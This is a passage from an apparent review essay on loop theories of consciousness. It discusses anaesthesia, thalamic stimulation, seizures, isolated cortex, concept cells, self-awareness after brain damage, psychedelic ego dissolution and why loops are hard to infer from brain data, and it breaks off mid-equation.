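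Anaesthetics also make activity more uniform. In *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*, Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022) found that layer 5 pyramidal neurons in mice began to fire in synchrony under anaesthesia, while other types of cortical cell did not. Casali and colleagues mention earlier work in which statistical measures of the links between areas rose when propofol made people unconscious. More synchrony between two areas is therefore not a reliable sign that they are exchanging the kind of signals needed for consciousness.

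According to *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, neurons in a rat's thalamus normally keep responding when something moves its whiskers, but high concentrations of isoflurane shorten the response to a brief initial burst. Researchers could restore the longer response in most neurons by applying tiny amounts of other drugs directly to them. This presumably did not wake the rat, so a lasting response in these neurons is not enough for consciousness.

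### Waking an anaesthetised monkey

Restoring consciousness while the anaesthetic is still present is a more demanding test than removing the drug. In 2020, Michelle Redinbaugh and colleagues stimulated the central lateral thalamus in macaques. This region is part of the intralaminar group of nuclei, which may act as a gate to conscious perception. According to *Brain state identification and neuromodulation to promote recovery of consciousness*, 50 electrical pulses a second roused the animals from stable anaesthesia.

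*Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness*, by Tasserie and colleagues, reports a similar result in monkeys under propofol. Stimulating the central thalamus woke the monkeys, and their brains again responded to sounds in ways that workspace theorists associate with conscious access. Stimulating a ventral part did not wake them. But *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* points out that the researchers did not run the sound test during ventral stimulation, so they could not show that these responses depended on the same part of the thalamus as waking did.

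The thalamus might restore consciousness by making feedback effective again, since switching off one of its nuclei uncouples the layer 5 cells. It might also strengthen cortical loops, as Schmitt and colleagues found in mice performing an attention task. Or the stimulation might wake the whole brain through its arousal systems, and the recovery of feedback might be one of many effects. All three explanations are consistent with a monkey opening its eyes and moving.

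The rate of stimulation matters as well. *Thalamus and consciousness*, a systematic review, describes an awake monkey in which stimulating the central lateral thalamus at certain rates caused lapses resembling absence seizures, in which a person briefly stops responding and stares. In other animals, using light to activate the area at a high rate increased arousal, while a low rate made them stop moving. In *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness*, Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues (2022) also stimulated the central lateral thalamus in macaques, to study how this can reduce consciousness. Stimulating the circuit between thalamus and cortex therefore does not always support consciousness, and the resulting pattern of activity appears to determine the effect.

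### Generalised seizures

A generalised seizure involves large parts of both sides of the brain. Neurons excite one another so strongly that their activity continues without outside input. If self-sustaining activity were sufficient for consciousness, people should remain conscious during many of these seizures. Instead, they usually lose awareness, although some brief types of seizure spare it.

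Epileptic discharges also resemble ignition, as workspace theory describes it, in several ways. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* describes experiments on people with generalised epilepsy in which identical magnetic pulses set off a discharge only some of the time. Hidden signs of the brain's excitability in the EEG before the pulse helped to explain the difference. The discharges outlasted the pulses that caused them, and a further pulse could end one early, much as a reset signal switches off a latch.

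During a discharge, however, the measured flow of information between areas fell sharply. It recovered when a real pulse ended the discharge, but a sham pulse had no such effect. Most of these events were discharges rather than full seizures, and people can remain aware during short discharges. The results show how an all-or-none, self-sustaining event can reduce communication across the brain, but not that this reduction causes the loss of awareness in a seizure.

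The two-neuron circuit from Fee's lecture shows why stronger loops can have this effect. The circuit amplifies what the neurons' inputs have in common and shrinks the difference between them. When each neuron excites the other with strength 0.8, the ratio of the common signal to the difference grows by a factor of 9. At strength 0.95, it grows by a factor of 39. The stronger loop sustains activity for longer, but the two neurons behave more alike, so their activity carries less information about how their inputs differed.

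The loss grows with the number of neurons. Ten neurons that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible patterns if they vary independently, but only 2 if they always switch together.

### Rhythms in the spinal cord

The spinal cord contains circuits that produce the rhythm of walking or swimming without instructions from the brain for each step. In the simplest account, which the physiologist Thomas Graham Brown proposed in the early twentieth century, one group of neurons bends a limb, another straightens it, and each inhibits the other. The active group silences the other until its own firing weakens. The other group then takes over, and the cycle repeats.

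The spinal cord of a lamprey, an eel-like fish, can keep up a swimming rhythm in a dish if the fluid around it contains chemicals that excite its neurons. The rhythm depends on this steady excitation, so it is not strictly self-sustaining. But the bistable circuit with w = 5 also needed a steady background input, and the simulated workspaces depend on a vigilance signal. The spinal rhythm involves recurrent signalling and lasts as long as the excitation does.

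Hardly anyone thinks that these circuits are conscious, mainly because their activity is so simple and repetitive. People with a completely severed spinal cord also do not feel what happens below the injury, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because they could not report any experience that occurred in the severed part of the cord.

### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

The same difficulty arises with cortex isolated by hemispherotomy, which might be a better candidate. In this operation, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by disconnecting the diseased part of the cortex, sometimes a whole hemisphere, from the other hemisphere, the thalamus and the brainstem, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient recovers and can use the other hemisphere to talk about their experiences. The isolated cortex receives no signals from outside, except for smell in some cases.

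*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) compared EEG from before and after surgery in 10 children who were awake both times. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large region at the back of one hemisphere in the other three. The later recordings came from roughly 7 to 35 months after surgery.

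Slow waves dominated the isolated cortex, while the EEG on the connected side still resembled wakefulness. The researchers summarised each recording with the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply the strength of the EEG falls from slow to fast rhythms. The exponent becomes more negative when people are unconscious. They compared the results with recordings from 44 healthy children. In nine patients, the exponent for the isolated cortex was outside the children's waking range, and in the tenth it was below that of all but one waking child. The average exponent for the isolated cortex matched the deeper stages of non-REM sleep.

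The connected hemisphere had also lost all its links with the other side, yet its activity did not slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore attribute the slow waves mainly to the loss of input from beneath the cortex. The waves were smaller and longer than in natural sleep and lacked spindles, the short bursts of faster rhythm that the thalamus generates.

This is one of the clearest cases of human brain tissue sustaining its own activity, since the isolated cortex has stayed active for months or years with almost no input. Its internal wiring loops remain, and fMRI shows that activity in distant parts of such a hemisphere still rises and falls together in the networks seen in healthy people. Some researchers have suggested that it could be an "island of awareness", with something like dreams. But the same networks can persist in deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma.

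Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness is probably absent or reduced, and they are right to be cautious. People woken from non-REM sleep report dreams in a sizeable minority of awakenings, and people with a genetic condition called Angelman syndrome are conscious despite prominent slow waves. Activity in the cortex was also already somewhat slow before the operation. More fundamentally, the evidence for the spectral exponent as a marker of consciousness comes from people who could eventually say whether they had been conscious, which an isolated cortex can never do.

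### What a loop theory has to add

Seizures and spinal rhythms rule out the simplest version of the theory, that any self-sustaining or recurrent activity is conscious. The obvious fix is to require varied activity, in which different parts of the circuit do different things while still affecting one another. Adding a condition only to exclude awkward cases is a poor defence of the theory. The condition is more convincing if it follows from the rest of the theory or correctly predicts results that nobody used to choose it.

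Variety has been part of integrated information theory from the start. Tononi argued that each experience is one of a vast number that a person could have had, so the brain must be able to enter a vast number of states. PCI grew out of this idea and later distinguished dreamers from dreamless sleepers who were equally unresponsive. This is a success for the theory, but PCI is not Φ, and the result is also consistent with other theories.

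Workspace theorists can also justify the condition, because a workspace has to broadcast one content rather than another, and neurons that all fire together cannot specify which. A seizure would then resemble ignition without content. Spinal circuits fail for a different reason, since they do not broadcast anything to systems for memory, planning and speech.

The condition fits Lamme's theory less easily, because his claim that recurrence makes processing conscious doesn't explain why the recurrence has to be varied. He could exclude seizures by saying that only varied activity can combine the features of an object. But that makes combining features essential, and Dehaene has argued that the brain can combine them unconsciously.

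Lamme might do better to appeal to the layer 5 cells. Phillips, Bachmann and Storm (2018), in *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells*, argue that the level and contents of consciousness depend on how input to the apical dendrite amplifies relevant signals. If feedback has no effect on a cell's firing under anaesthesia, recurrent processing has stopped, and Lamme needs no extra condition to explain why the person is unconscious. The connection with the thalamus would matter because it keeps feedback effective, and this would also explain why the background conditions that Block suggested are needed. This account would not explain the seizures. Requiring a particular type of cortical cell would also exclude the spinal cord only by definition, unless the theory explained what was special about that cell.

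Isolated cortex cannot yet show whether varied activity or connections with the thalamus and brainstem matter more for consciousness, because it has lost both. Colombo and colleagues suggest testing it with magnetic pulses. A high perturbational complexity index (PCI) would show that cortex can support varied interactions on its own, and theorists would then have to decide whether to call isolated cortex conscious.

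Varied activity and interaction between parts are still not enough to pick out conscious systems. In a computer simulation of the weather, a small disturbance in one place spreads to many others and affects each differently, and each region's state feeds back into its neighbours. A theory that excluded seizures by also requiring varied activity would need another reason to exclude the simulation, or it would imply that the simulation is conscious.

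## Studies of the brain's representation of the self

Under Hofstadter's theory, a weather simulation is not conscious, because no part of it represents the simulation itself. To support the theory, researchers would need evidence of how a brain represents people and things, especially the person it belongs to.

### Neurons that respond to one person

The best candidates for Hofstadter's symbols are "concept cells", neurons in the medial temporal lobe that respond to one person, place or thing in many different forms. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight epilepsy patients as they looked at pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The recordings covered 993 "units", each a single neuron or a small group of neighbouring neurons that the electrodes could not separate.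 Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of the 132 responded to different pictures of the same person or thing.

One neuron fired to all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and weakly or not at all to other people and things. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. A third unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. Its activity seemed to depend on which building the patient thought it was, although the two buildings look somewhat alike. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes later recordings in which a neuron responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name.

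Hofstadter's symbols also become active when a person only thinks of something. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, found this in 33 of 61 concept neurons. These neurons fired to a picture of something other than their own concept only when the task required the patient to compare the two.

The groups of neurons that respond to related people overlap, as Hofstadter's symbols do. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston and to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. New associations of this kind can form within hours.

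In 2025, Cao and colleagues proposed that some neurons identified as concept cells respond to faces that look alike, whoever they belong to. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that Cao's team showed each picture only once and set a low threshold for counting a response. Quian Quiroga helped discover concept cells, so he has a stake in the dispute, but visual similarity cannot explain a response to a spoken name.

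Concept cells do not fully match Hofstadter's symbols. People who have lost the medial temporal lobe on both sides can usually recognise things and remember many facts, so their symbols must be elsewhere. Arruda and Quian Quiroga regard concept cells as pointers that help the brain form memories of events, with the details stored across the cortex. When a concept cell for Aniston fires, researchers can infer that the patient is seeing or thinking of her, but there is no evidence that the brain uses the firing to represent the thinking as well as the actress.

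Concept neurons also do not have to keep firing. In the 2005 experiment, about a third of the responsive cells kept firing for up to a second after the picture disappeared, while others stopped when it disappeared or earlier. Bausch and colleagues found that concept neurons could stop firing completely and then become active again when the patient needed the concept. If concept neurons are good evidence of how symbols work, a symbol can last without self-sustaining activity.

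The firing of concept neurons is related to conscious perception. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* reports that it begins about 300 ms after a picture appears and varies with what the patient perceives. But Reber and colleagues found that some neurons in the same region respond to pictures that patients say they have not seen. Concept neurons also become active again during sleep, according to *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*.

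A self-symbol would need something more specific, such as a concept cell for the patient. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) shows one signal that responded to pictures of both the patient and his daughter. It came from several neurons that the researchers could not separate, so one neuron may have responded to him and another to her. Even a neuron that responded only to his picture might represent only a familiar face.

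Pronouns would make a better test. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe hippocampal neurons that respond to a particular person and also to pronouns referring to that person. A neuron that represents the patient himself should respond to "I" when he says it and to "you" when someone addresses him, but not to "I" when someone else says it.

### Judging oneself and judging others

Brain scans cover far more of the brain than electrodes do, but each measurement averages over many neurons. In the usual experiment, people judge whether words such as "honest" describe them and then whether the words describe someone else. Judgements about oneself typically produce more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and other areas along the cortical midline, where the two hemispheres face each other. According to *Cortical Midline Structures and Autobiographical-Self Processes* (Araujo, Kaplan and Damasio,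 2013), the idea that these areas are specific to the self came from such comparisons.

*Neural Representations of the Self and the Mother for Chinese Individuals* points out that people are far more familiar with themselves than with strangers, which is why some researchers compare the self with the person's mother instead. In *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief*, statements about oneself produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex than statements about other people. But those other people included both public figures and people close to the participant, so familiarity may explain some of the difference.

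Attention is another possible explanation. *Causal Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Neural Systems* describes a general bias towards information about oneself in perception, attention, memory and decisions.

Memory contributes too, since people may judge whether they are honest by recalling what they have done. *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking* compared patterns of brain activity when people judged themselves, judged others, introspected and remembered their own past. The patterns from each of the other three tasks helped to explain medial prefrontal activity during self-judgement, partly through features the tasks shared and partly through features unique to one of them. The paper concludes that the area combines several kinds of internal information. A classifier that distinguishes self-judgements from judgements of others might therefore be detecting recall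 or introspection rather than a representation of the self.

Recordings from monkeys allow a cleaner comparison, although they concern movement. *Pragmatic representations of self- and others' action in the monkey putamen* examined neurons in the putamen, a structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. Of 234 neurons related to action, 153 responded only when the monkey acted, 30 only when the experimenter did, and 51 in both cases. *Brain mechanisms underlying self-other distinction for bodily self-recognition* explains that such experiments need a second individual because a neuron that fires when a monkey acts may also fire when the monkey watches someone else do the same thing.

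In these recordings, neural activity differs between the monkey's own actions and another's. But a neuron that fires only when the monkey moves may simply help produce the movement, so its selectivity does not show that it represents the self.

### Self-awareness after brain damage

If the self-symbol depended on the midline areas that show activity in brain scans, destroying them should impair self-awareness. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula*, tested this in R, a 57-year-old man whose brain was damaged by a viral infection in 1980. He had lost about 90% of his insula, an area that receives signals from the body, and about 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex. The infection had also destroyed his right medial prefrontal cortex and badly damaged the left. His memory for new events was very poor.

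The researchers secretly put black eye shadow on R's nose and sat him in front of a mirror 15 minutes later. He noticed it at once and wiped it off. He also picked himself out of ordinary photographs without error, including some taken decades after the infection. When the photographs showed only faces, he recognised his own in 8 of 16, but never mistook another face for his.

R could also tell what he was controlling. He moved a box on a screen with a mouse while a computer took over for part of the time, and his ratings of his own control fell by the normal amount as the computer's share increased. Tickling himself felt weaker than being tickled by someone else. He could also follow thoughts about thoughts, and told an interviewer, "I'm aware that you're aware that I'm aware."

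But his picture of himself was out of date. R rated himself as introverted, while his mother and sister considered him outgoing. He had been more reserved before the infection, and his amnesia seems to have kept him from learning that he had changed. He also insisted that he could smell normally. He could not identify a lemon while blindfolded, but when he saw it he said he could smell it.

The experiment with the box shows that R still did the moment-to-moment updating that builds Hofstadter's self-symbol, but little of it changed his lasting view of his personality. A self can evidently survive for decades after much of this longer-term updating has stopped.

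R's case is good evidence that self-awareness does not require an intact insula, anterior cingulate or medial prefrontal cortex. He had also lost the medial temporal lobe on both sides, so self-awareness does not require the concept cells there either. Caregivers reported basic self-awareness within two weeks of the injury, which makes it less likely that other areas had taken over. Philippi and colleagues add that if other areas can take over, the damaged ones were not strictly necessary.

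They suggest that self-awareness arises from interactions among several areas, including the brainstem, thalamus and posterior midline cortex, which the infection had largely spared. Hofstadter could accept this because he never assigned the self-symbol to a particular place. For the same reason, damage to one area cannot refute his theory. R was conscious and self-aware, so his case cannot show whether consciousness depends on having a self.

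### Experience without a sense of self

Some people say that under psychedelic drugs they lost all sense of self but continued to have experiences. If these reports are accurate, they are a serious problem for the claim that an active self-symbol constitutes consciousness. They are harder to explain than the moments of absorption Blackmore raised, because these people describe a self that disappeared completely, even from the background.

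The strongest reports of losing the self, or "ego dissolution", come from users of 5-MeO-DMT, a fast-acting psychedelic. *Psychedelic ego-dissolution* (Day and Zahavi, 2026) analysed 411 reports from users of the drug. Ego dissolution appeared in 223 of them, and 69 described an extreme form. The writer Michael Pollan, for example, wrote that everything telling him he existed had been destroyed, "and yet I remained conscious".

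The philosophers Chris Letheby and Raphaël Millière have both used reports like Pollan's to argue that people can be conscious without any sense of self. Millière lists six forms of self-consciousness, including thinking of oneself as oneself, knowing where one is, and feeling that one's body and thoughts are one's own. He argues that the drug can remove all six.

Day and Zahavi agree that people can lose each of the six, but think that a minimal form of self always remains. They call it "for-me-ness", meaning that an experience always belongs to someone, from a first-person point of view. They argue partly that terror makes sense only if what is happening matters to someone. They also note that Pollan later described the "ego" as an inner neurotic that runs the mind, so he may have lost his ordinary personality and kept a bare point of view.

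This reading of Pollan is plausible, but it gives Hofstadter's theory little support. For-me-ness is supposed to be intrinsic to every experience and to require no reflection or knowledge of who one is. Hofstadter's self-symbol contains a great deal of such knowledge. If people can lose nearly all of it and still feel terror, for-me-ness may be necessary for experience even if the self-symbol is not.

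Hofstadter's best reply is that self-representation comes in degrees. *Unifying Theories of Psychedelic Drug Effects* describes effects that range from a slight softening of the ego at low doses to its dissolution at high ones. People can also lose some parts of the self without losing others. Of the reports that Day and Zahavi analysed, about 16% describe losing a sense of place or time, and 9% describe losing ownership or control of the body. A simple self-representation could remain after the more complex parts are lost.

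If this reply is right, experience should fade as the self-symbol shrinks. People who describe infinite bliss or overwhelming terror do not seem to be describing a faint experience. But Timmermann and colleagues, whom Day and Zahavi cite, found that at its peak the drug can produce a state with very few distinctions, so experience may become simpler while remaining intense. Researchers could test this by giving people different doses and measuring whether their experience becomes less varied as their self-representation shrinks.

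Hofstadter could also question the reports, since people write them after the self has returned. They may have had a self-representation at the time and forgotten it, or they may have pieced together an experience they never had. Many say they cannot properly describe or remember what happened. Graziano's argument about reports implies that the brain must have registered something about the state for anyone to mention it later. But it might have registered only the terror, without representing the person who felt it.

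This is a good reason to be cautious about claims that the self disappeared completely, but a weaker reason to deny that people had any experience. Anyone who doubts all later reports would also have to doubt that people experience dreams.

*Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* (Millière, Carhart-Harris and colleagues, 2018) compares psychedelics with meditation, which can also disrupt the sense of self. Meditators reach such states without a drug that alters much of the brain's activity at once. But some traditions teach that there is no self, and this may influence how meditators describe their experiences.

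### A three-part test for a self-representing loop

A convincing case for a loop of the kind Hofstadter describes would need three findings:

1. **Researchers can decode a representation of the self.** A classifier should recognise the same pattern of activity when the person sees their own face, hears their name or says "I". The pattern should be absent, or clearly different, when they think of someone they know equally well.

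2. **The pattern represents the brain's own current activity.** Let S be the self-pattern, A the activity of other symbols, and X the stimulus and the task. Knowing S should reduce uncertainty about A even when X is already known, which in the notation of information theory is I(S; A | X) > 0. Suppose that a person looks at a blank screen and chooses at random to imagine either Aniston or the Opera House. Before anyone examines S, there is one bit of uncertainty about which it is. If a classifier can use S to name the right one 75% of the time, S supplies about 0.19 bits.

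3. **Changing the pattern changes that activity.** If experimenters altered the self-pattern so that it represented the person as thinking of the Opera House, the activity of the Aniston and Opera House symbols should change in a predictable way. The experimenters would also have to show that the stimulation had not spread to those symbols directly or simply made the person more alert.

The second finding needs more than a correlation, because any neuron that receives signals from the Aniston symbol will carry some information about it. Errors would be stronger evidence. If the self-pattern sometimes indicated the Opera House while the Aniston symbol was active, and the person then wrongly reported imagining the Opera House, the pattern would be representing the person's thoughts. The unit that responded to a misidentified temple may have misrepresented a building in a similar way.

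The experiment in *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons* (2010) could serve as a model for the third finding. Patients looked at two overlapping images while a computer decoded the firing of neurons that responded to one or the other. When a patient concentrated on one image, the computer made it clearer. Patients often succeeded on the first attempt, raising the activity of some neurons and lowering that of others.

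This completed a loop from the neurons to the screen and back through the patient's eyes. But the computer did the decoding, and the images did not represent the patient. In a strange loop, the brain would have to do the decoding itself.

A phone could pass a version of this test, since a false low battery reading can switch on a power-saving mode that changes what the phone does. Passing would therefore show that a system has a self-representing loop, but not that it is conscious or that its levels are tangled as Hofstadter requires. To connect the loop with consciousness, researchers would also have to break it while leaving perception and memory intact, and test whether the person's experience faded.

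## Why loops are hard to identify in brain data

Researchers have to find a loop before they can break it to see what depends on it. Brains contain an enormous number of closed paths of connections, and researchers can rarely tell from recordings of activity which of these paths a signal has travelled.

### Feedback wiring is everywhere

A connectome is a map of neurons and the synapses between them. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, analysed the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 127,978 neurons. They counted a connection only if it had at least five synapses. The chance that one randomly chosen neuron connects to another is 0.000161. Yet 93.3% of the neurons belong to a single "strongly connected component", a group in which a path leads from every neuron to every other. The shortest path from one neuron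 in this group to another averages 4.42 steps.

Nearly every neuron in the fly's brain therefore lies on a wiring loop. The same is true of 2,825 of the 3,013 neurons in a larva, according to *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026). In *Necessary conditions for a self-reading loop*, Kopel (2026) reports an even higher share, 144,122 of 146,769 neurons, for a connectome that includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord, and counts connections with a single synapse. If lying on a loop were enough for experience, almost all neurons in the fly would meet the condition, including those that move its legs.

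A giant component of this kind is weak evidence of how a brain is organised. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) reports that the component stays almost the same size when a program swaps the fly's connections at random but keeps each neuron's number of inputs and outputs. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (2026) similarly finds that models of the fly's nerve cord produce rhythmic activity with both real and rewired connections, although the real wiring coordinates opposing muscles best.

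Random rewiring removes most two-way connections, so they are better evidence of the brain's design than loops that survive rewiring. When one fly neuron connects to another, the chance of a connection back is 0.138, more than 800 times the chance for a random pair. About 61% of the neurons have at least one two-way connection. But Lin and colleagues found that the most common kind joins an excitatory neuron to an inhibitory one, creating negative feedback, which tends to shorten activity.

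Feedback is also dense in early sensory processing. *The Connectome and the Quest for the Functional Logic* (2026) finds it at every stage of early smell processing in the fly. *Organization of feedback projections to mouse primary visual cortex* (Morimoto, Uchishiba and Saleem, 2021) identifies more than 24 brain areas that send signals to V1.

The most detailed data on a mammal's visual cortex come from Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. They recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in one mouse while it watched videos, then reconstructed the same cubic millimetre of tissue from electron microscope images. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, and covers parts of V1 and three higher areas. In 1979 Francis Crick gave almost exactly this combination of wiring and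 activity data as an example of something impossible to ask for. Researchers can now check whether neurons that respond alike also connect to each other, although people have so far corrected the automated reconstruction of only some neurons.

Even with a wiring diagram, it is hard to tell which half of a two-way connection is the feedback. *Connectivity Matrix Seriation via Relaxation* orders the neurons in a simulated network so that most connections run forwards, and labels the rest recurrent. Across 1,000 runs from random starting points, the method usually labelled the same half of each two-way pair as recurrent. The label depended on the whole network, so recording only the two neurons would not reveal it.

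Kopel tried to find a narrower criterion than membership of a loop. He considered a walker that steps at random from neuron to neuron along the synapses, and looked for groups of neurons in which the walker stays longer than it takes for its position to stop depending on where it started. A signal could then spread through the group before leaving it. In two flies, the system that tracks which way the fly is facing met this criterion, while the centres for smell and learning did not. Kopel then registered the test in advance and ran it on a third fly. The walker stayed in the heading system 1.40 times as long as its position took to stop depending on its starting point, compared with 0.35 times in the learning centre and 0.19 times in the smell centre.

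The criterion does pick out a group of neurons, but the result depends on how connections are counted and modeled. In the third fly, the ratio fell to 0.84 when Kopel ignored connections with fewer than five synapses. In a simple model that distinguished excitation from inhibition, no group met the criterion when all connections counted. As a further test, Kopel proposes silencing about 30 particular neurons, which should make the fly lose its sense of direction in the dark. If it did, this would support the idea that the loop holds the heading, but Kopel does not regard passing any of these tests as evidence of experience.

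### Inferring loops from activity

Researchers who study people cannot see individual synapses, so they usually infer the direction of signals from recordings. One common method is Granger causality. To test whether area A influences area B, a program predicts B's activity from B's own past, then predicts it again using A's past as well. The result is

F = ln(error variance without A / error variance with A)

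If A's past does not help, F is zero. If F is above zero in both directions, the two areas seem to form a loop.

This method can fail when recordings are slow. If signals take 10 ms to travel each way, they can go round a loop 100 times between two brain scans taken 2 seconds apart. Blood flow also takes seconds to respond to neural activity, and the delay varies between areas, so two areas may seem to have acted in the wrong order.

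Dynamic causal modelling is meant to account for such delays. Researchers write several models, each describing how the areas might influence one another and how neural activity produces the measured signal. A program fits each model to the data and compares them, with a penalty for complexity. But it can compare only the models researchers give it. If signals pass through the thalamus and every model leaves the thalamus out, the best-scoring model may contain a feedback connection that does not exist.

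Recordings from separate cortical layers use anatomy instead to identify feedback. *Laminar functional magnetic resonance imaging in vision research* explains that feedforward connections from the thalamus to V1 end mainly in layer 4, whereas feedback ends outside it. Powerful scanners can detect this difference in people. Activity above and below layer 4, but not in it, therefore suggests feedback. However, some lateral connections also end in the upper layers, and blood draining towards the surface of the brain blurs the layers together. Even clear evidence of feedback would not show that the signal had gone round the loop again.

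Other researchers look at frequency. Some evidence links rhythms of about 20 cycles per second to feedback, so when two areas share such a rhythm, one may be sending feedback to the other. But a third area could be driving both, or both could be responding to the same stimulus. A shared response to the stimulus accounted for most of the synchrony in the Cogitate experiment.

### How a hidden source imitates a loop

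Suppose that the thalamus sends a signal s to two cortical areas that have no connection with each other. It reaches A after 10 ms and B after 30 ms. With time in milliseconds,

A(t) = s(t − 10) + noise

B(t) = s(t − 30) + noise

Let s vary unpredictably from moment to moment with variance 1, and let each area have its own unpredictable noise with variance 0.25. B's past then says nothing about its present, so a prediction from it has an error variance of 1.25. But A received the same part of the signal 20 ms earlier. The best prediction of B is 0.8 times A's activity at that time, which reduces the error variance to 0.45. Granger causality from A to B is

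F = ln(1.25/0.45) ≈ 1.02

It is zero in the other direction because the signal always reaches B later. The analysis therefore finds a strong one-way influence where there is none.

A second, independent signal from the thalamus that reaches B after 10 ms and A after 30 ms is enough to make the two areas look like a loop. Each area's past then helps predict the other, so F is above zero in both directions. Recording the thalamus too would solve the problem in this example, because A would add nothing to a prediction of B that already included s. But EEG and MEG pick up the thalamus poorly, and a real brain has many other possible sources of shared signals.

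*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes a simpler case, in which two areas are either both active or both quiet on each trial. One area might drive the other, or they might excite each other. If researchers record only the overall activity of each area, both explanations can fit the data equally well. An experiment on ignition can have the same problem if frontal and visual areas are both strongly active when participants see the stimulus and weakly active when they don't.

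Hidden input can also make the activity it drives look self-sustaining. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish whose true circuit was known. When the models had to predict future activity from past activity alone, the true circuit did worse than simply predicting that activity would stay at its average. This happened because the circuit's activity dies away without sensory input, and in the data that input never stopped. Judging the models only by their errors would have favored one in which activity persists by itself.

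### False connections in strongly recurrent networks

Wiring inferred from neural activity can be wrong even when every neuron is recorded and no source within the circuit is hidden. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, tested methods for this kind of inference. If one neuron drives two others, those two will fire together, and a good method should attribute their correlation to the shared input. Das and Fiete found that even sophisticated methods, with unlimited data from every cell, tend to infer connections between neurons that are highly correlated but unconnected. The error arises when the model used for inference differs from how the network behaves, as it always does for a real brain.

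In the simulations described in Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), the false connections appeared when the loops were strong. The researchers kept the wiring of the networks the same and changed only the strength of the connections. Weak connections made the network respond like a sensory area, medium ones amplified the input, and strong ones let the network act as a memory.

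Self-sustaining activity needs strong positive feedback, which makes neurons fire together. Inferring loops from brain data is therefore least reliable in the circuits that matter most to some loop theories.

Das and Fiete suggest temporarily suppressing the network so that it is far from its usual state and the loops would have less effect on its activity patterns. With enough data of this kind, even simple correlations could estimate the wiring better than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary recordings.

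Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, propose another solution based on timing. A direct connection between two neurons produces a sharp correlation in their firing at a short delay, while a path through a third neuron produces a slower, broader one. They use only the fastest part of the correlations, where direct connections dominate and the effect of shared input fades. In a simulation of 1,000 neurons, they estimated the connections among 200 neurons from 5.6 hours of activity, without using recordings from the other 800.

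The method assumes that neurons fire irregularly and that the network as a whole is in a steady state. It therefore does not apply while a network's collective activity is switching between patterns, as happens during ignition. Researchers might still apply it to the same network at rest, but they would learn only about the network's wiring, not whether activity later circulated through it. The method also requires the precise timing of impulses from individual neurons, which EEG and fMRI cannot provide.

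### Standard methods applied to a microprocessor

Methods for analysing brain data are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried them on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors as it started up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

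The researchers first removed one transistor at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, so someone careless might have concluded that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. Such a transistor does something basic that the game needs, such as helping to add two numbers.

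The chip also had rhythms that differed between regions and looked rather like brain rhythms. They were by-products of the computation and revealed little about where information was going.

Jonas and Kording then applied Granger causality to the combined activity of known parts of the chip. The registers, which store numbers, and the accumulator, which holds results, form a loop because they affect each other. The analysis correctly found an influence from the registers to the accumulator, but during *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction. During *Donkey Kong*, it falsely detected communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

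Jonas and Kording accept that some methods might work better on a brain than on a microprocessor, or the reverse. But they point out that the chip should in many ways have been easier to analyze, since it has one type of transistor, no random variation and no unrecorded parts. They also say that more carefully chosen tasks, such as making the chip repeat a single calculation, could have made the results more informative. Their experiment is a good reason to test a method on a known circuit before trusting it to find loops in a brain.

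### A loop and a chain with the same output

Even perfect knowledge of a circuit's total activity may not reveal whether the circuit contains a loop. *Memory without feedback in a neural network* describes a chain that holds a memory by passing activity along, and a simple version of this chain can produce exactly the same total activity as a loop.

Take a population that excites itself with strength w = 0.9. If its rate is 1 when the input stops, the one-population equation gives

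r(t) = exp(−0.1t/τ)

Now take a long chain in which each stage excites only the next. Stage 0 starts at 1 and the others at 0. Stage 0 simply decays, and each later stage k follows

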